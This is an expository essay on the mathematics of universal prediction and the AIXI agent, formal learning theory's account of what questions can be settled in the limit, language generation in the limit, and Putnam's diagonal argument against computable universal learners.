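# What idealized optimal agents assume about the world, and what happens when the assumptions fail

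## Universal prediction, the AIXI agent and the assumptions they make

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It concerns a learner who sees the start of a sequence and has to forecast the rest, knowing only that the source follows a law some computer program could compute. Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964 and its main theorem in 1978. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it from predicting to acting, and named the resulting agent AIXI. Nobody can run either one, since both need unlimited computation, but they serve as ideals that show how well a learner could do without that limit.

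Strong theorems hold for both universal prediction and AIXI. But each theorem relies on the learner's assumptions about which worlds are possible, and its guarantee no longer holds if those assumptions are false. False assumptions often do a predictor little harm, but they may do an agent more, because its choices affect what it will see and what it can still do later.

A Bayesian learner must choose which hypotheses to consider and how much weight to give each before seeing any data. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, credits Solomonoff with a universal way to make both choices. Most of the presuppositions lie in these choices.

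### Programs as hypotheses

Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, sets up the problem with a black box that emits bits one at a time. The data stream is the infinite sequence a learner would receive if the box never stopped. It is generated by a probability law μ, unknown to the learner, where μ(x) is the probability that the stream begins with the string x. Given the bits so far, the learner has to state the probability that the next bit is 1. The law can be deterministic, as for the binary digits of π, or it can describe flips of a biased coin or a process in which every bit depends on all the bits before it. It only has to be computable, which means that some program gives μ(x) for any x after finitely many steps.

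Solomonoff used programs as hypotheses and weighted them by length. The programs run on a fixed reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which can imitate every other computer when given the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on that machine. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. For a law μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

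A hypothesis of complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K). That is the chance of hitting on its shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so every extra bit of program halves the weight. The programs form a code in which none is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights at or below one. The universal mixture M is then the weighted sum

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), over all hypotheses ν.

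The hypotheses form a slightly wider class than the computable laws, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure assigns probabilities to finite strings, but their total may fall short of one; the shortfall is the chance that a process hangs and emits nothing further. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approach the value from below through better and better estimates, without ever knowing how near it has come. The wider class is the convenient one. A program can list all its members, and the mixture, as Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, recount, then belongs to the class itself. (It is still not computable, which matters later.)

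The learner predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability M(1|x) = M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. This ratio applies Bayes' rule, so a hypothesis that gave the observed string a high probability makes up a larger share of M(x) and has more weight in the next forecast. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) traces the method's two principles to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the observations, and to Ockham, who would select the simplest.

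### What dominance guarantees

Nearly everything known about M as a predictor comes from one observation. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property is dominance. To see what it buys, measure forecasts by log loss, the sum over time of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, a forecast of 1/4 costs two, and certainty that proves right costs nothing. The probability of a whole string is the product of the successive forecasts, so −log₂ M(x) is the total log loss of M on x. Taking logarithms on both sides of the inequality gives

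−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The universal mixture never loses more than K(μ) bits to a forecaster who knew the law all along, however long the stream.

The argument so far has not assumed that μ is true, because the inequality holds for every string and every hypothesis in the sum. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* illustrates this by imagining that the mixture contains an exact copy of you, which sees the same bits and has a tiny weight because you are complicated. M does at most a fixed number of bits worse than that copy. The same kind of bound holds for every computable forecaster on every data stream, whatever produces the stream. The assumption of a computable law is needed only to get from "not much worse than the best program" to "close to the truth".

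That step is Solomonoff's theorem. Suppose μ really does generate the bits. Averaged over the streams that μ might produce, the excess loss of M is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M from μ, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and by dominance it stays below K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural units. The divergence over many observations is the sum of the expected divergences at each single forecast. And by Pinsker's inequality each of those is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts. (The forecasts of M for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one; Milovanov hands the missing part to one of the two bits, which does no harm.) The result, with the constant that Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give, is

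Σ E[(M(1|x) − μ(1|x))²] ≤ K(μ) · (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 · K(μ),

where the sum runs over all time steps, x is the string seen so far, and E is the average over streams drawn from μ. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, print the bound without the half, because they add up the errors for both symbols. An infinite sum of squares can only stay finite if the terms die away, so M's forecasts converge to those of μ with probability 1.

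Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, this law takes 100 bits to write down on the reference machine, and the coin is tossed a million times. A forecaster who knows the law has an expected log loss of 0.8813 bits per toss, or about 881,300 bits in total. M's expected total is at most 100 bits higher, while a forecaster who always treats the coin as fair loses a million bits. The expected sum of squared differences between M's forecasts and the true probability is at most 34.7. Each toss on which M's forecast is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such tosses is at most 3,466, or about one in 290.

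For a deterministic law of 100 bits, a learner that always guesses the bit M favors makes at most 100 mistakes in total. Each wrong guess means that M gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, so M(x) falls by at least half. By dominance, M(x) never falls below 2^(−100), so this can happen at most 100 times.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee after a million coin tosses if the law governing them takes a million bits to describe. It then allows an excess loss of one bit per toss, which a forecaster who always answers "one half" can match without learning anything. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter (1999) therefore treats the theorem as the justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

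Even when every assumption holds, the theorem has two further limits. The first is that it bounds the total error but not when the errors occur. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on AIXI and its relatives, therefore calls the convergence both fast and slow, because M makes few errors but no computable rate bounds how quickly its predictions converge. Suppose the stream has been all zeros. M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to a 1 at step n. Some very large numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions, so the probability of a 1 rises again at those steps. The second limit is that the learner cannot calculate how much more error the bound allows, because no program computes K.

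The other limit is that convergence is guaranteed only with probability 1, so M can fail on exceptional streams. These streams can still pass every computable statistical test for having come from μ. For fair coin tosses, Hutter and Muchnik built a version of M and a sequence that passes every such test, yet M's forecasts on it do not settle at one half. Milovanov's predictor converges on every sequence that passes the tests. It uses the single best explanation of the data so far, chosen by a score that adds program length to misfit. Its proven error bound is much larger, growing like K(μ) · 2^(1.5·K(μ)). For a law of 100 bits that is of the order of 10^47, against 35 for Solomonoff's predictor, though Milovanov suspects that a better proof would lower it. For most purposes the exceptional streams matter little, since they have probability zero if the law is true.

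### From predicting to acting

An agent acts between observations, and its actions can change what it observes. In Hutter's model, the agent chooses an action at each time step, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the agent's next action.

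Rewards over an infinite future could add up to infinity, so the model discounts them. The reward at step k counts with a factor γ_k, and the factors have a finite sum. The commonest choice is geometric, γ_k = γ^k for some γ below one. With γ = 0.99, all but one percent of the total weight lies in the next 459 steps, and an agent that plans that far ahead neglects almost nothing. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the weight that remains:

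V(π, ν, h) = E[γ_t·r_t + γ_(t+1)·r_(t+1) + …] / (γ_t + γ_(t+1) + …).

The division keeps every value between 0 and 1.

An agent that knew the true environment μ could pick the policy with the highest value in μ. AIXI does not know μ, so it picks the policy with the highest value in a mixture ξ instead. This mixture has the same form as M. It is the sum of all lower semicomputable environments, with each environment ν weighted by 2^(−K(ν)), and it treats actions as inputs that the environments respond to but do not predict. To find the best policy, AIXI alternates between maximizing over its next action and averaging over the percepts that might follow, up to the horizon. The value of a policy in ξ is also the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, with weights updated by Bayes' rule as the history grows. AIXI therefore has no separate exploration rule, and it tries something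 new when doing so has a higher average value, including the later benefits of knowing more.

AIXI is still used as a formal upper bound on intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind and co-written by Hutter, places AIXI at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level systems through superintelligence. The scale is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable environments and reward functions, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI has the top score by construction, because the score averages exactly the quantity that AIXI maximizes. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal weights, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. The report lists three core assumptions: that the environment is computable, that prior probabilities follow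 Solomonoff's weights, and that someone has specified a horizon or a discount. The upper bound is only as meaningful as the weights used to define it, and Leike concludes from his own results that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

### What AIXI learns, and what it need not learn

The convergence theorem for M has a counterpart for agents, called on-policy value convergence. If the true environment μ is any computable environment and the agent follows any policy π, the difference between the value of π in ξ and its value in μ goes to zero with probability 1. The agent's expectations about how well it will do if it keeps following π therefore become accurate over time.

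Leike's proof starts from dominance, which carries over. The mixture gives every history at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a learner whose distribution dominates the true one comes to agree with it about the entire future, not just the next percept. The largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event shrinks to zero. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the values computed from the two distributions can't differ by more than that largest difference.

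The theorem covers the policy that the agent follows but does not cover actions that the agent never takes. In a simple example, an agent chooses between two levers. Each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 0.6. Each pull of the right lever gives a reward of 1 if the world is of type A and 0 if it is of type B. The agent has only these two hypotheses, discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9, and chooses by the same rule as AIXI. Staying with the left lever has value 0.6. Trying the right lever once leads to a value of 1 in a type A world. In a type B world, the agent gets no reward for one turn and then returns to the left lever, for a value of 0.54. The right lever is therefore worth trying if the agent's weight on A exceeds about 0.13.

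Let the weight be 1/8, just below that. The agent pulls the left lever, receives 0.6 as it expected, and learns nothing about the right one, because everything it has seen would be the same in A and B. The weight therefore stays at 1/8, and the agent pulls the left lever forever. Its predictions about its own rewards are all correct, but if the world is of type A, it forgoes 0.4 at every step without ever finding out.

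Genewein and colleagues describe the favorable side of this trait, which is that AIXI explores when it expects exploration to increase its reward and stops once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. The lever example shows that AIXI can also stop while still quite uncertain, if it expects to gain less reward from knowing the answer than it would lose by finding out. A system that only predicts cannot stop gathering information in this way, because it sees the next bit whatever it forecasts.

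### Where the assumptions enter

The three assumptions that Genewein and colleagues list are the ones needed to define AIXI. Any claim that AIXI, or its predictor M, will do well in a given world depends on further assumptions.

The law of the world, μ, has to be computable because every candidate for the true law in the sum that defines the mixture is computable. If no program computes μ, then K(μ) is infinite, the factor 2^(−K(μ)) is zero, and dominance guarantees only that M(x) ≥ 0. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, calls Solomonoff's premise "apparently harmless". Leike, who works under the same premise, considers it a rather weak assumption when the class is this large.

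The law μ must also be fixed, but a fixed law can include change. A computable μ may depend on the date and on everything that has happened, so it can cover seasons, aging machinery and opponents who learn. Genewein and colleagues are right to count such non-stationary environments as within AIXI's scope. But the bounds in the theorems depend on K(μ), the length of the shortest single program that covers the whole data stream, changes included. If the rules change at times and in ways that no short program anticipates, even as probabilities, each change adds the length of its own description to K(μ), and an endless series of such changes can make K(μ) infinite.

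Simplicity enters through the weights, and it matters less for prediction than its fame suggests. Dominance needs only some positive weight w on the true law. The bound on the summed squared error is then ½ ln(1/w), as Hutter and Muchnik note, and M still converges. The preference for short programs makes the bound smaller for simpler laws. The weights matter more for an agent, because they affect the average it maximizes from its first action. With a weight of 1/7 instead of 1/8, the agent with the two levers would have tried the right one.

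Program length depends on the choice of reference machine. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two, and this is usually presumed harmless. The constant adds at most a fixed number of bits to M's total log loss, but in AIXI it affects the weights given to environments and therefore the choice of actions.

The mixture ξ ranges over environments that programs can at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is not computable, so no hypothesis in the mixture describes a world containing another AIXI. The theory thus assumes that the agent is more computationally powerful than anything it will meet. No hypothesis describes the agent's own workings as part of the world either. The definitions treat agent and environment as separate systems that exchange only actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic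 model and observes that it suits a chess program better than a machine whose computer is part of the world it is trying to predict.

The last assumption, that mistakes can be undone, appears in none of the formulas. Value is always measured from the present history onward, so on-policy convergence holds even in a trap, a state with low reward that the agent cannot leave. The agent there correctly comes to expect low reward. We can conclude that AIXI will eventually do well only if we also assume that the environment lets it recover. Textbook reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually does this by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Video games satisfy this condition because a player who loses starts again. Leike leaves it out because the physical world does not satisfy it. For example, a robot that drives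 off a cliff may not survive.

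## Which questions a learner can settle in the limit

A learner can correct a false assumption only if its observations could at some point count against that assumption. Formal learning theory is the study of when this is possible, including which questions a learner can settle by watching a data stream and what it must presuppose to settle them. The theory grew out of two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the other by the cognitive scientist Mark Gold, who had reached the same idea independently. Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte later developed it into a general account of scientific inquiry.

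### Success without certainty

In this theory, a hypothesis is the set of data streams on which it is true, and a presupposition is the set of data streams that could occur, as far as the learner knows. A method is any rule that takes the observations so far and either gives an answer or declines to give one yet. It settles a question in the limit if, on every data stream the presupposition allows, it eventually gives the right answer and never changes it again.

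*Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) illustrates this with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and wants to know whether they are all black. A bold method answers yes after the first black raven and switches to no if a raven of another color turns up. On every data stream, it eventually settles on the right answer. A skeptical method answers only when the evidence leaves no alternative, so if all the ravens are black, it never answers. In that case the bold method is right from the first raven on, but the ornithologist can never be certain of the answer, because the next raven could be white.

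A learner can become certain about some hypotheses but cannot succeed even in the limit on others. The table lists six standards of success. Its examples assume only that every swan is black or white and that the supply of swans never ends.

| Standard | What the method does | Set of data streams | Level for computable methods | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification with certainty | Announces "true" for good if and only if the hypothesis is true | Open | Σ1 | Some swan is black |
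| Refutation with certainty | Announces "false" for good if and only if the hypothesis is false | Closed | Π1 | No swan is black |
| Decision with certainty | Announces the right answer for good in either case | Open and closed | Δ1 | The third swan is black |
| Verification in the limit | Settles on "true" if and only if the hypothesis is true | Countable union of closed sets | Σ2 | Only finitely many swans are black |
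| Refutation in the limit | Settles on "false" if and only if the hypothesis is false | Countable intersection of open sets | Π2 | Infinitely many swans are black |
| Decision in the limit | Settles on the right answer in either case | Both of the last two kinds | Δ2 | Exactly two swans are black |

"Open" and "closed" are terms from topology. A set of data streams is open if every stream in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership in the set. Observing that beginning verifies the hypothesis. A closed set is the complement of an open one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), which Schulte revised in June 2026, points out that verifiable hypotheses also satisfy topology's axioms for open sets. Any disjunction of verifiable hypotheses is verifiable, even an infinite one, but a conjunction is guaranteed to be verifiable only if it is finite.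 Observation can verify that the first raven is black, and the same goes for each later raven, but no finite number of observations verifies that they all are.

A method can verify in the limit that only finitely many swans are black by answering "false" whenever the latest swan is black and "true" otherwise. If the black swans run out, it settles on "true". If they don't, it keeps returning to "false" and never settles on "true". Some hypotheses meet none of the six standards. One example is that half of all swans are black in the long run, which means that, for every margin of error, the proportion of black swans eventually stays within that margin of one half. A method can verify this for any single margin only in the limit, and no method can verify or refute it for all the infinitely many margins together, even in the limit.

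### What a computable method can settle

So far a method could be any function. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a machine can settle if it may change its answer finitely often and need not signal when it has finished. The machine receives a number and prints a series of yeses and noes in answer to a question about that number, and its last answer has to be right.

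Logicians rank such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many alternations of "there is" and "for all" precede a condition that a program can check. The claim that a given program halts is Σ1, because it means there is a step by which the program has stopped. The claim that it runs forever is Π1, because it means that for all steps, the program has not yet stopped. The claim that a program halts on only finitely many inputs is Σ2, because it means there is a bound such that, for all larger inputs and all numbers of steps, the program has not yet halted. The negation of a Σ2 claim is Π2, and questions that can be written in both forms are Δ2.

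Putnam proved that the questions a machine can settle by trial and error are exactly those in Δ2. One direction follows directly from the definition. If the machine's guesses always settle on the correct answer, then the answer is yes exactly when there is a stage after which the machine always guesses yes, which is a Σ2 claim. The same holds for no, so the question is in Δ2.

For the other direction, suppose that "yes" and "no" both have the Σ2 form. Each answer is then correct exactly when it has a witness, a number that passes an endless series of checks. The machine lists candidate witnesses for the two answers alternately and runs more and more checks on each. At every stage it gives the answer supported by the first candidate on the list that has not yet failed. The wrong answer has no witness, so each of its candidates eventually fails, while the right answer has at least one that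 never fails. Once every candidate ahead of the first witness on the list has failed, the machine's answer never changes again.

In *Limiting recursion*, the other paper in the journal, Gold likewise defined a problem as solved in the limit if an algorithm keeps guessing forever and, from some point on, its guesses are correct and never change. Logicians know the result as the Limit Lemma, which *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* (2025) traces to Joseph Shoenfield. The levels in the table extend this idea to programs that read observations as they arrive. The universal mixture M is not computable, but it is limit-computable to any fixed precision. For example, the estimates of M(x) never decrease, so when rounded down to the nearest thousandth they can change at most a thousand times.

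### The characterization theorem

Suppose a question has finitely or countably many possible answers, and exactly one of them is true on each data stream that the presupposition allows. According to a theorem stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some method, computable or not, settles the question in the limit if and only if each answer is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable claims.

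The condition suffices because Putnam's procedure works with refutable claims in place of witnesses. The learner lists all the claims, each of which is one way for some answer to be true. At every stage, it gives the answer that goes with the first unrefuted claim on the list. Every false claim before the first true one is eventually refuted, and after that the learner's answer no longer changes.

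The condition is also necessary. If a method settles the question, then any answer A is true exactly when there is a stage from which the method always outputs A. There is such a stage if A is true, and there is none if A is false, because the method never settles on a wrong answer. So A is equivalent to the disjunction "the method always outputs A from stage 1 on, or from stage 2 on, or from stage 3 on", and so forth. Each of these claims is refutable, since a single different output at or after the given stage refutes it.

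Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2015), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, prove a version of this result for learners who may receive true observations about the world in any order. Their version replaces refutable claims with claims that become refutable after some initial observation. For example, "exactly two swans are black" becomes refutable once two black swans have been observed. Their proof shows that a method that settles a question must have a locking sequence for every world, which is a finite series of true observations after which no further true observations can move the method off the right answer. Otherwise someone could construct a data stream that moves it off the right answer infinitely often.

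A Bayesian learner has to reject a hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it. John Earman conjectured that this never prevents success, because Bayesian updating from a suitable prior can settle any question that some method can settle. Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for data with only two possible observations, such as bits, but the general case is still open. For computable learners, the requirement can prevent success. Kelly and Schulte found a hypothesis whose truth a program can settle in the limit, but only if it may keep a contradicted hypothesis for a while, since it may need time to detect the contradiction.

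### Black swans and white swans

The encyclopedia uses swans to show that a question can be solvable even if neither answer is falsifiable. The learner presupposes that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, and wants to know which. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either color could still be the exception. The bold method from the raven example, which keeps an answer until the evidence contradicts it, fails here because no finite number of observations contradicts either answer. A learner who starts by answering "white" could see only black swans forever and treat them all as exceptions.

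A majority rule succeeds. The learner starts with "black", switches to "white" when more than 70 percent of the swans so far are white, and switches back when more than 70 percent are black. Suppose the truth is "white", with 100 black exceptions in all. From the 334th swan on, black swans make up less than 30 percent of the sample, whatever order they came in, so the learner answers "white" and never changes again. With a million exceptions, this happens after about 3.3 million swans. The learner doesn't know how many exceptions there are, so it never knows whether it has passed this point.

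The characterization theorem explains why some such rule had to exist. The answer "white" is a disjunction of refutable claims: no swan is black, or at most one is, or at most two are, and so on. "Black" is a disjunction of the same kind. If the learner lists the claims for the two colors alternately and applies the general procedure, the first unrefuted claim always belongs to the color with fewer exceptions so far. The procedure is therefore equivalent to a majority vote.

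Without the presupposition, any sequence of black and white swans can occur, and "neither" becomes a third possible answer. No method can settle this question, because for any method there is a sequence on which it fails. The sequence starts with white swans until the method outputs "white". One black swan follows, then white swans until the method outputs "white" again, and this pattern repeats. If at some point the method never returns to "white", all the swans from then on are white, so "white" is correct and the method fails to settle on it. If the method always returns to "white", the sequence contains infinitely many swans of each color. The correct answer is then "neither", but the method outputs "white" infinitely often, so it never settles on "neither".

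The 70 percent rule can fail in two ways when the presupposition is false. In the first, the colors come in blocks, each just long enough to make the rule change its answer. When the rule switches to "white", about 70 percent of the sample is white. If only black swans follow, the white share falls below 30 percent once the sample has grown by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. A block of white swans then reverses the answer once the sample has grown by the same factor again. If the rule starts with "black" and the first swan is white, the answer changes at swans 1, 4, 11, 27, 64, 151, 354 and 827. By the millionth swan it has changed sixteen times, most recently at swan 727,474, and it will keep changing forever. But the changes become less frequent, and a learner who has seen none for half a million swans might well conclude that the answer had settled.

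In the second case the colors strictly alternate. If the first swan is white, the rule switches to "white" at once. After that the share of black swans never rises above one half, so its answer stays "white" forever. This answer is false, since half of all swans are black, but the learner can't tell from its record of answers whether the rule has failed or succeeded.

The first pattern is endless revision, and the second is undetected error, which produces no symptom. The repeated changes in the first pattern are a symptom, but an ambiguous one, because any number of changes is compatible with the presupposition. The exceptions might have run out just after the last change.

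A second method that monitors the presupposition itself would only partly help. It could flag the strictly alternating swans, for example. The claim that the swans are eventually all one color is verifiable in the limit, but the same construction, with white swans and an occasional black one, shows that it is not refutable in the limit. So no monitor settles on "false" in exactly the cases where the presupposition is false. Whether a learner could test the presupposition of a computable law is the same kind of question.

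### Reliable relative to what?

The swan rule is reliable given one presupposition and unreliable given a weaker one, so we can call it reliable only relative to a presupposition. Suppes (1998), in *Review of The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, quotes Kelly's description of this stance as "neither to accept nor to reject the scientist's assumptions". Kelly asks only whether reliable inquiry is possible relative to them. Suppes observes that the logic of inquiry therefore doesn't examine the assumptions, though he grants that another scientist who doesn't share them could. AIXI has no other scientist to do this, and because its hypotheses are fixed from the start, it can't question an assumption built into all of them.

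Background assumptions matter even in the raven example. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, notes that the usual treatment rules out the possibility that there are nonblack ravens the ornithologist will never see. If such worlds are possible, each has a counterpart with the same data stream in which all ravens are black. A method gives the same answers in both worlds, so it has to fail in one of them.

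Suppes also objects that the theory demands success on every possible data stream. Most statisticians regard a result that holds with probability one as about as close to certainty as one can get in the real world, and Suppes doubts that science offers any interesting case where the remaining streams matter. Solomonoff's convergence theorem is a result that holds with probability one. But the probability in such a theorem comes from the law that the learner presupposes to be in its class. Someone who is certain that the swans will eventually be all of one color gives probability zero to strict alternation. To find out what happens when a presupposition is false, one has to look at streams to which the learner gives probability zero.

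The theory can handle probabilistic hypotheses, even though no finite sample logically contradicts the claim that a coin is fair. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) extends the topological account to random samples. In this version, the learner's probability of giving the right answer must approach one as the sample grows.

### The long run and the short run

Wesley Salmon objected to judging methods by their success in the limit, because such success is compatible with any behavior in the short run. In Schulte's exact version of the objection, a reliable method can be changed to adopt any hypothesis on any one finite body of evidence. If the method is otherwise left as it was, it is still reliable, because one changed answer makes no difference to the limit. For example, a rule that gives the answer "this coin always lands heads" for the first 1,000 tosses,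 and then follows the observed frequency, reaches the same limit as a rule that follows the frequency from the start.

Learning theorists reply that a learner can have other goals besides reaching the truth, such as reaching it with few changes of mind. Schulte's example comes from Nelson Goodman. Emeralds are grue(t) if they are green before time t and blue from then on. (Goodman's own definition differs slightly.) The learner presupposes that all emeralds are green or that they are all grue(t) for some t. If it answers "green" until a blue emerald appears, it changes its mind at most once. Suppose another learner predicts a switch to blue at time 10 after seeing only green emeralds. If the emeralds stay green, it must eventually change its answer to "green", or it would never reach the truth if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald can then force a second change. So a reliable method that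 never changes its mind more than once must answer "green" or give no answer while it has seen only green emeralds.

This determines what the learner may conclude but not how soon. A further goal rules out waiting. It requires that no other reliable method do at least as well at reaching the truth on every data stream and better on some. Only the rule that answers "green" at once meets both goals. Results of this type also support a defense of Ockham's razor.

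The reply doesn't work for the swans, however. Whatever a reliable method has seen, enough white swans will make it output "white", enough black swans after that will make it output "black", and so on without end. No reliable method has a fixed limit on how often it changes its answer, so this standard doesn't distinguish the 70 percent rule from a more eccentric one.

When even success on every data stream is unattainable, Lin suggests looking for the best kind of convergence that is still possible instead of giving up. For the raven question with hidden ravens, Lin proposes a method that reaches the truth almost everywhere and never abandons the truth after stating it. No other method succeeds in all the same worlds and more. "Almost everywhere" is meant in a topological sense. Among the worlds that contain nonblack ravens, those in which all of them stay hidden are negligible, because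 any finite evidence could still be followed by a visible nonblack raven. A method that keeps answering no while it sees only black ravens fails in every world where the answer is yes, and so does the skeptic.

Lin proves that only methods that eventually generalize from black ravens meet this standard. The argument assumes that if a method must fail in some worlds, they should be the topologically negligible ones. A person who thinks someone is probably hiding white ravens would see no reason to accept that assumption.

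Neither reply sets a limit on how long the learner will take to find the truth. This is a serious gap for an agent that discounts the future, because a guarantee that takes effect only much later is worth almost nothing to it.

### Generating instead of identifying

The goal also affects which questions a learner can solve. In Gold's work on language learning, an adversary picks a language from a known list and shows the learner its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner sees no examples of strings outside the language, and it has to settle on the right entry in the list. Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible even for some very simple families of languages. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept this setting but required the learner only to produce, from some point on, new strings that belong to the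 language. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages.

An example with sets of integers instead of strings illustrates Gold's result. The list of possible sets contains every evenly spaced sequence of integers that runs upward from some starting number, and every one that runs in both directions. The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 upward". The learner must eventually guess this, because it would be true if the adversary carried on in the same way. The adversary then shows −2 and continues upward until the learner guesses "all integers from −2 upward". If the adversary repeats this forever with lower and lower starting numbers, it shows every integer, and the learner never stops revising its guess.

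A learner can easily produce new members of these sets. It takes the greatest common divisor of the differences between the numbers it has seen and adds it to the largest of those numbers. All the differences are multiples of the true spacing, so their greatest common divisor is too, and the result belongs to the set. This works once the learner has seen two distinct numbers, although it may never find out where the sequence starts or whether it starts at all.

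*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner that uses the first language on the list that fits the examples can get stuck. If that language contains everything in the true one and more, no example will ever contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method therefore keeps a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in all the earlier ones, and generates from the last one it has reached. The true language eventually joins the chain permanently, and every language after it is a subset of it, so the output is valid. The algorithm may still produce only a small part of the true language, and later work, most recently *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), investigates how much a generator can cover.

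Even the modest goal of eventually producing only new strings from the language requires an assumption about which languages are possible. If the language could be any infinite set of strings, an adversary can defeat any learner by always showing a new string that the learner has never produced, and letting the language consist of only the strings it shows. Every string the learner produces then either has already been shown or is not in the language. In *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found the exact condition a family of possible languages must meet for a learner to succeed, and checked the proof by computer. It must be possible to assign each language a finite set of its own strings, called its witness, so that for any finite sample, all the languages that contain the sample and whose witnesses lie within it have infinitely many strings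 in common. Every countable family meets this condition, including any family of computable languages, since there are only countably many programs.

Weakening a presupposition can make the task impossible here too. Li and colleagues recount that two groups of researchers, in 2025 and 2026, found a pair of families of languages for which generation is possible if the learner knows which family the language comes from, but impossible if it knows only that the language comes from one of the two.

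*GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of results in this field, covers a stricter goal, in which the learner proposes whole languages from the list instead of single strings. Its proposals must eventually lie within the true language, and the adversary may mix the learner's earlier output into the examples. For one list of just three languages, no deterministic learner succeeds, even with unlimited memory. Without its own output in the examples, the learner could identify the true language from any finite list. The difficulty arises because the learner's output affects what it observes later, as an agent's actions always do.

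## Why the learner must be more powerful than the worlds it learns

An opponent who can run a learner's program can always show the learner the outcome it rates least likely. Hilary Putnam turned this observation into a proof in the mid-1950s and published it in 1963, in a volume on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It follows that any learner that can learn every computable world, such as Solomonoff's predictor, must be uncomputable. None of its hypotheses then describes a world that contains it.

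### Putnam's diagonal argument

Carnap wanted an inductive logic, in which logic alone would fix how strongly any evidence confirms any prediction. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), a doctoral thesis on Solomonoff's theory, reconstructs Putnam's case against this program. In the simplified form that later writers use, Putnam set two conditions for an inductive method. If a computable pattern continues, the probabilities that the method gives to its continuation must approach one. The method must also be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions.

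For any computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence of bits that p never learns to predict. Assume that p gives its probabilities as fractions, so that a program can compare them with one half. To build the sequence, we start with no bits and repeatedly run p on the bits so far. If p gives a 1 a probability above one half, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The sequence is computable because a program can carry out these steps. Since p never gives the next bit a probability above one half, its log loss grows by at least one bit at every step.

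The sequence can be very simple. After k ones in n bits, Laplace's rule of succession gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. The forecast starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The sequence is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the forecast stays close to 1/2 forever even though the pattern is obvious.

For a more sophisticated predictor p, the sequence is more complicated, but only slightly more complicated than p itself. If the program for p takes 10,000 bits and the instructions for doing the opposite of what it predicts take another 200, then by dominance the universal mixture M has a total log loss of at most 10,200 bits on this sequence, however long it runs. The predictor p has a log loss of at least a million bits on the first million symbols.

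Carnap accepted the proof but rejected the first condition. A true hypothesis might at every stage have a simpler rival that fits the data equally well, and a method that prefers simplicity would then never accept the true one. Solomonoff's weights rule this out. They add up to at most one, so only finitely many hypotheses can have more weight than the true one.

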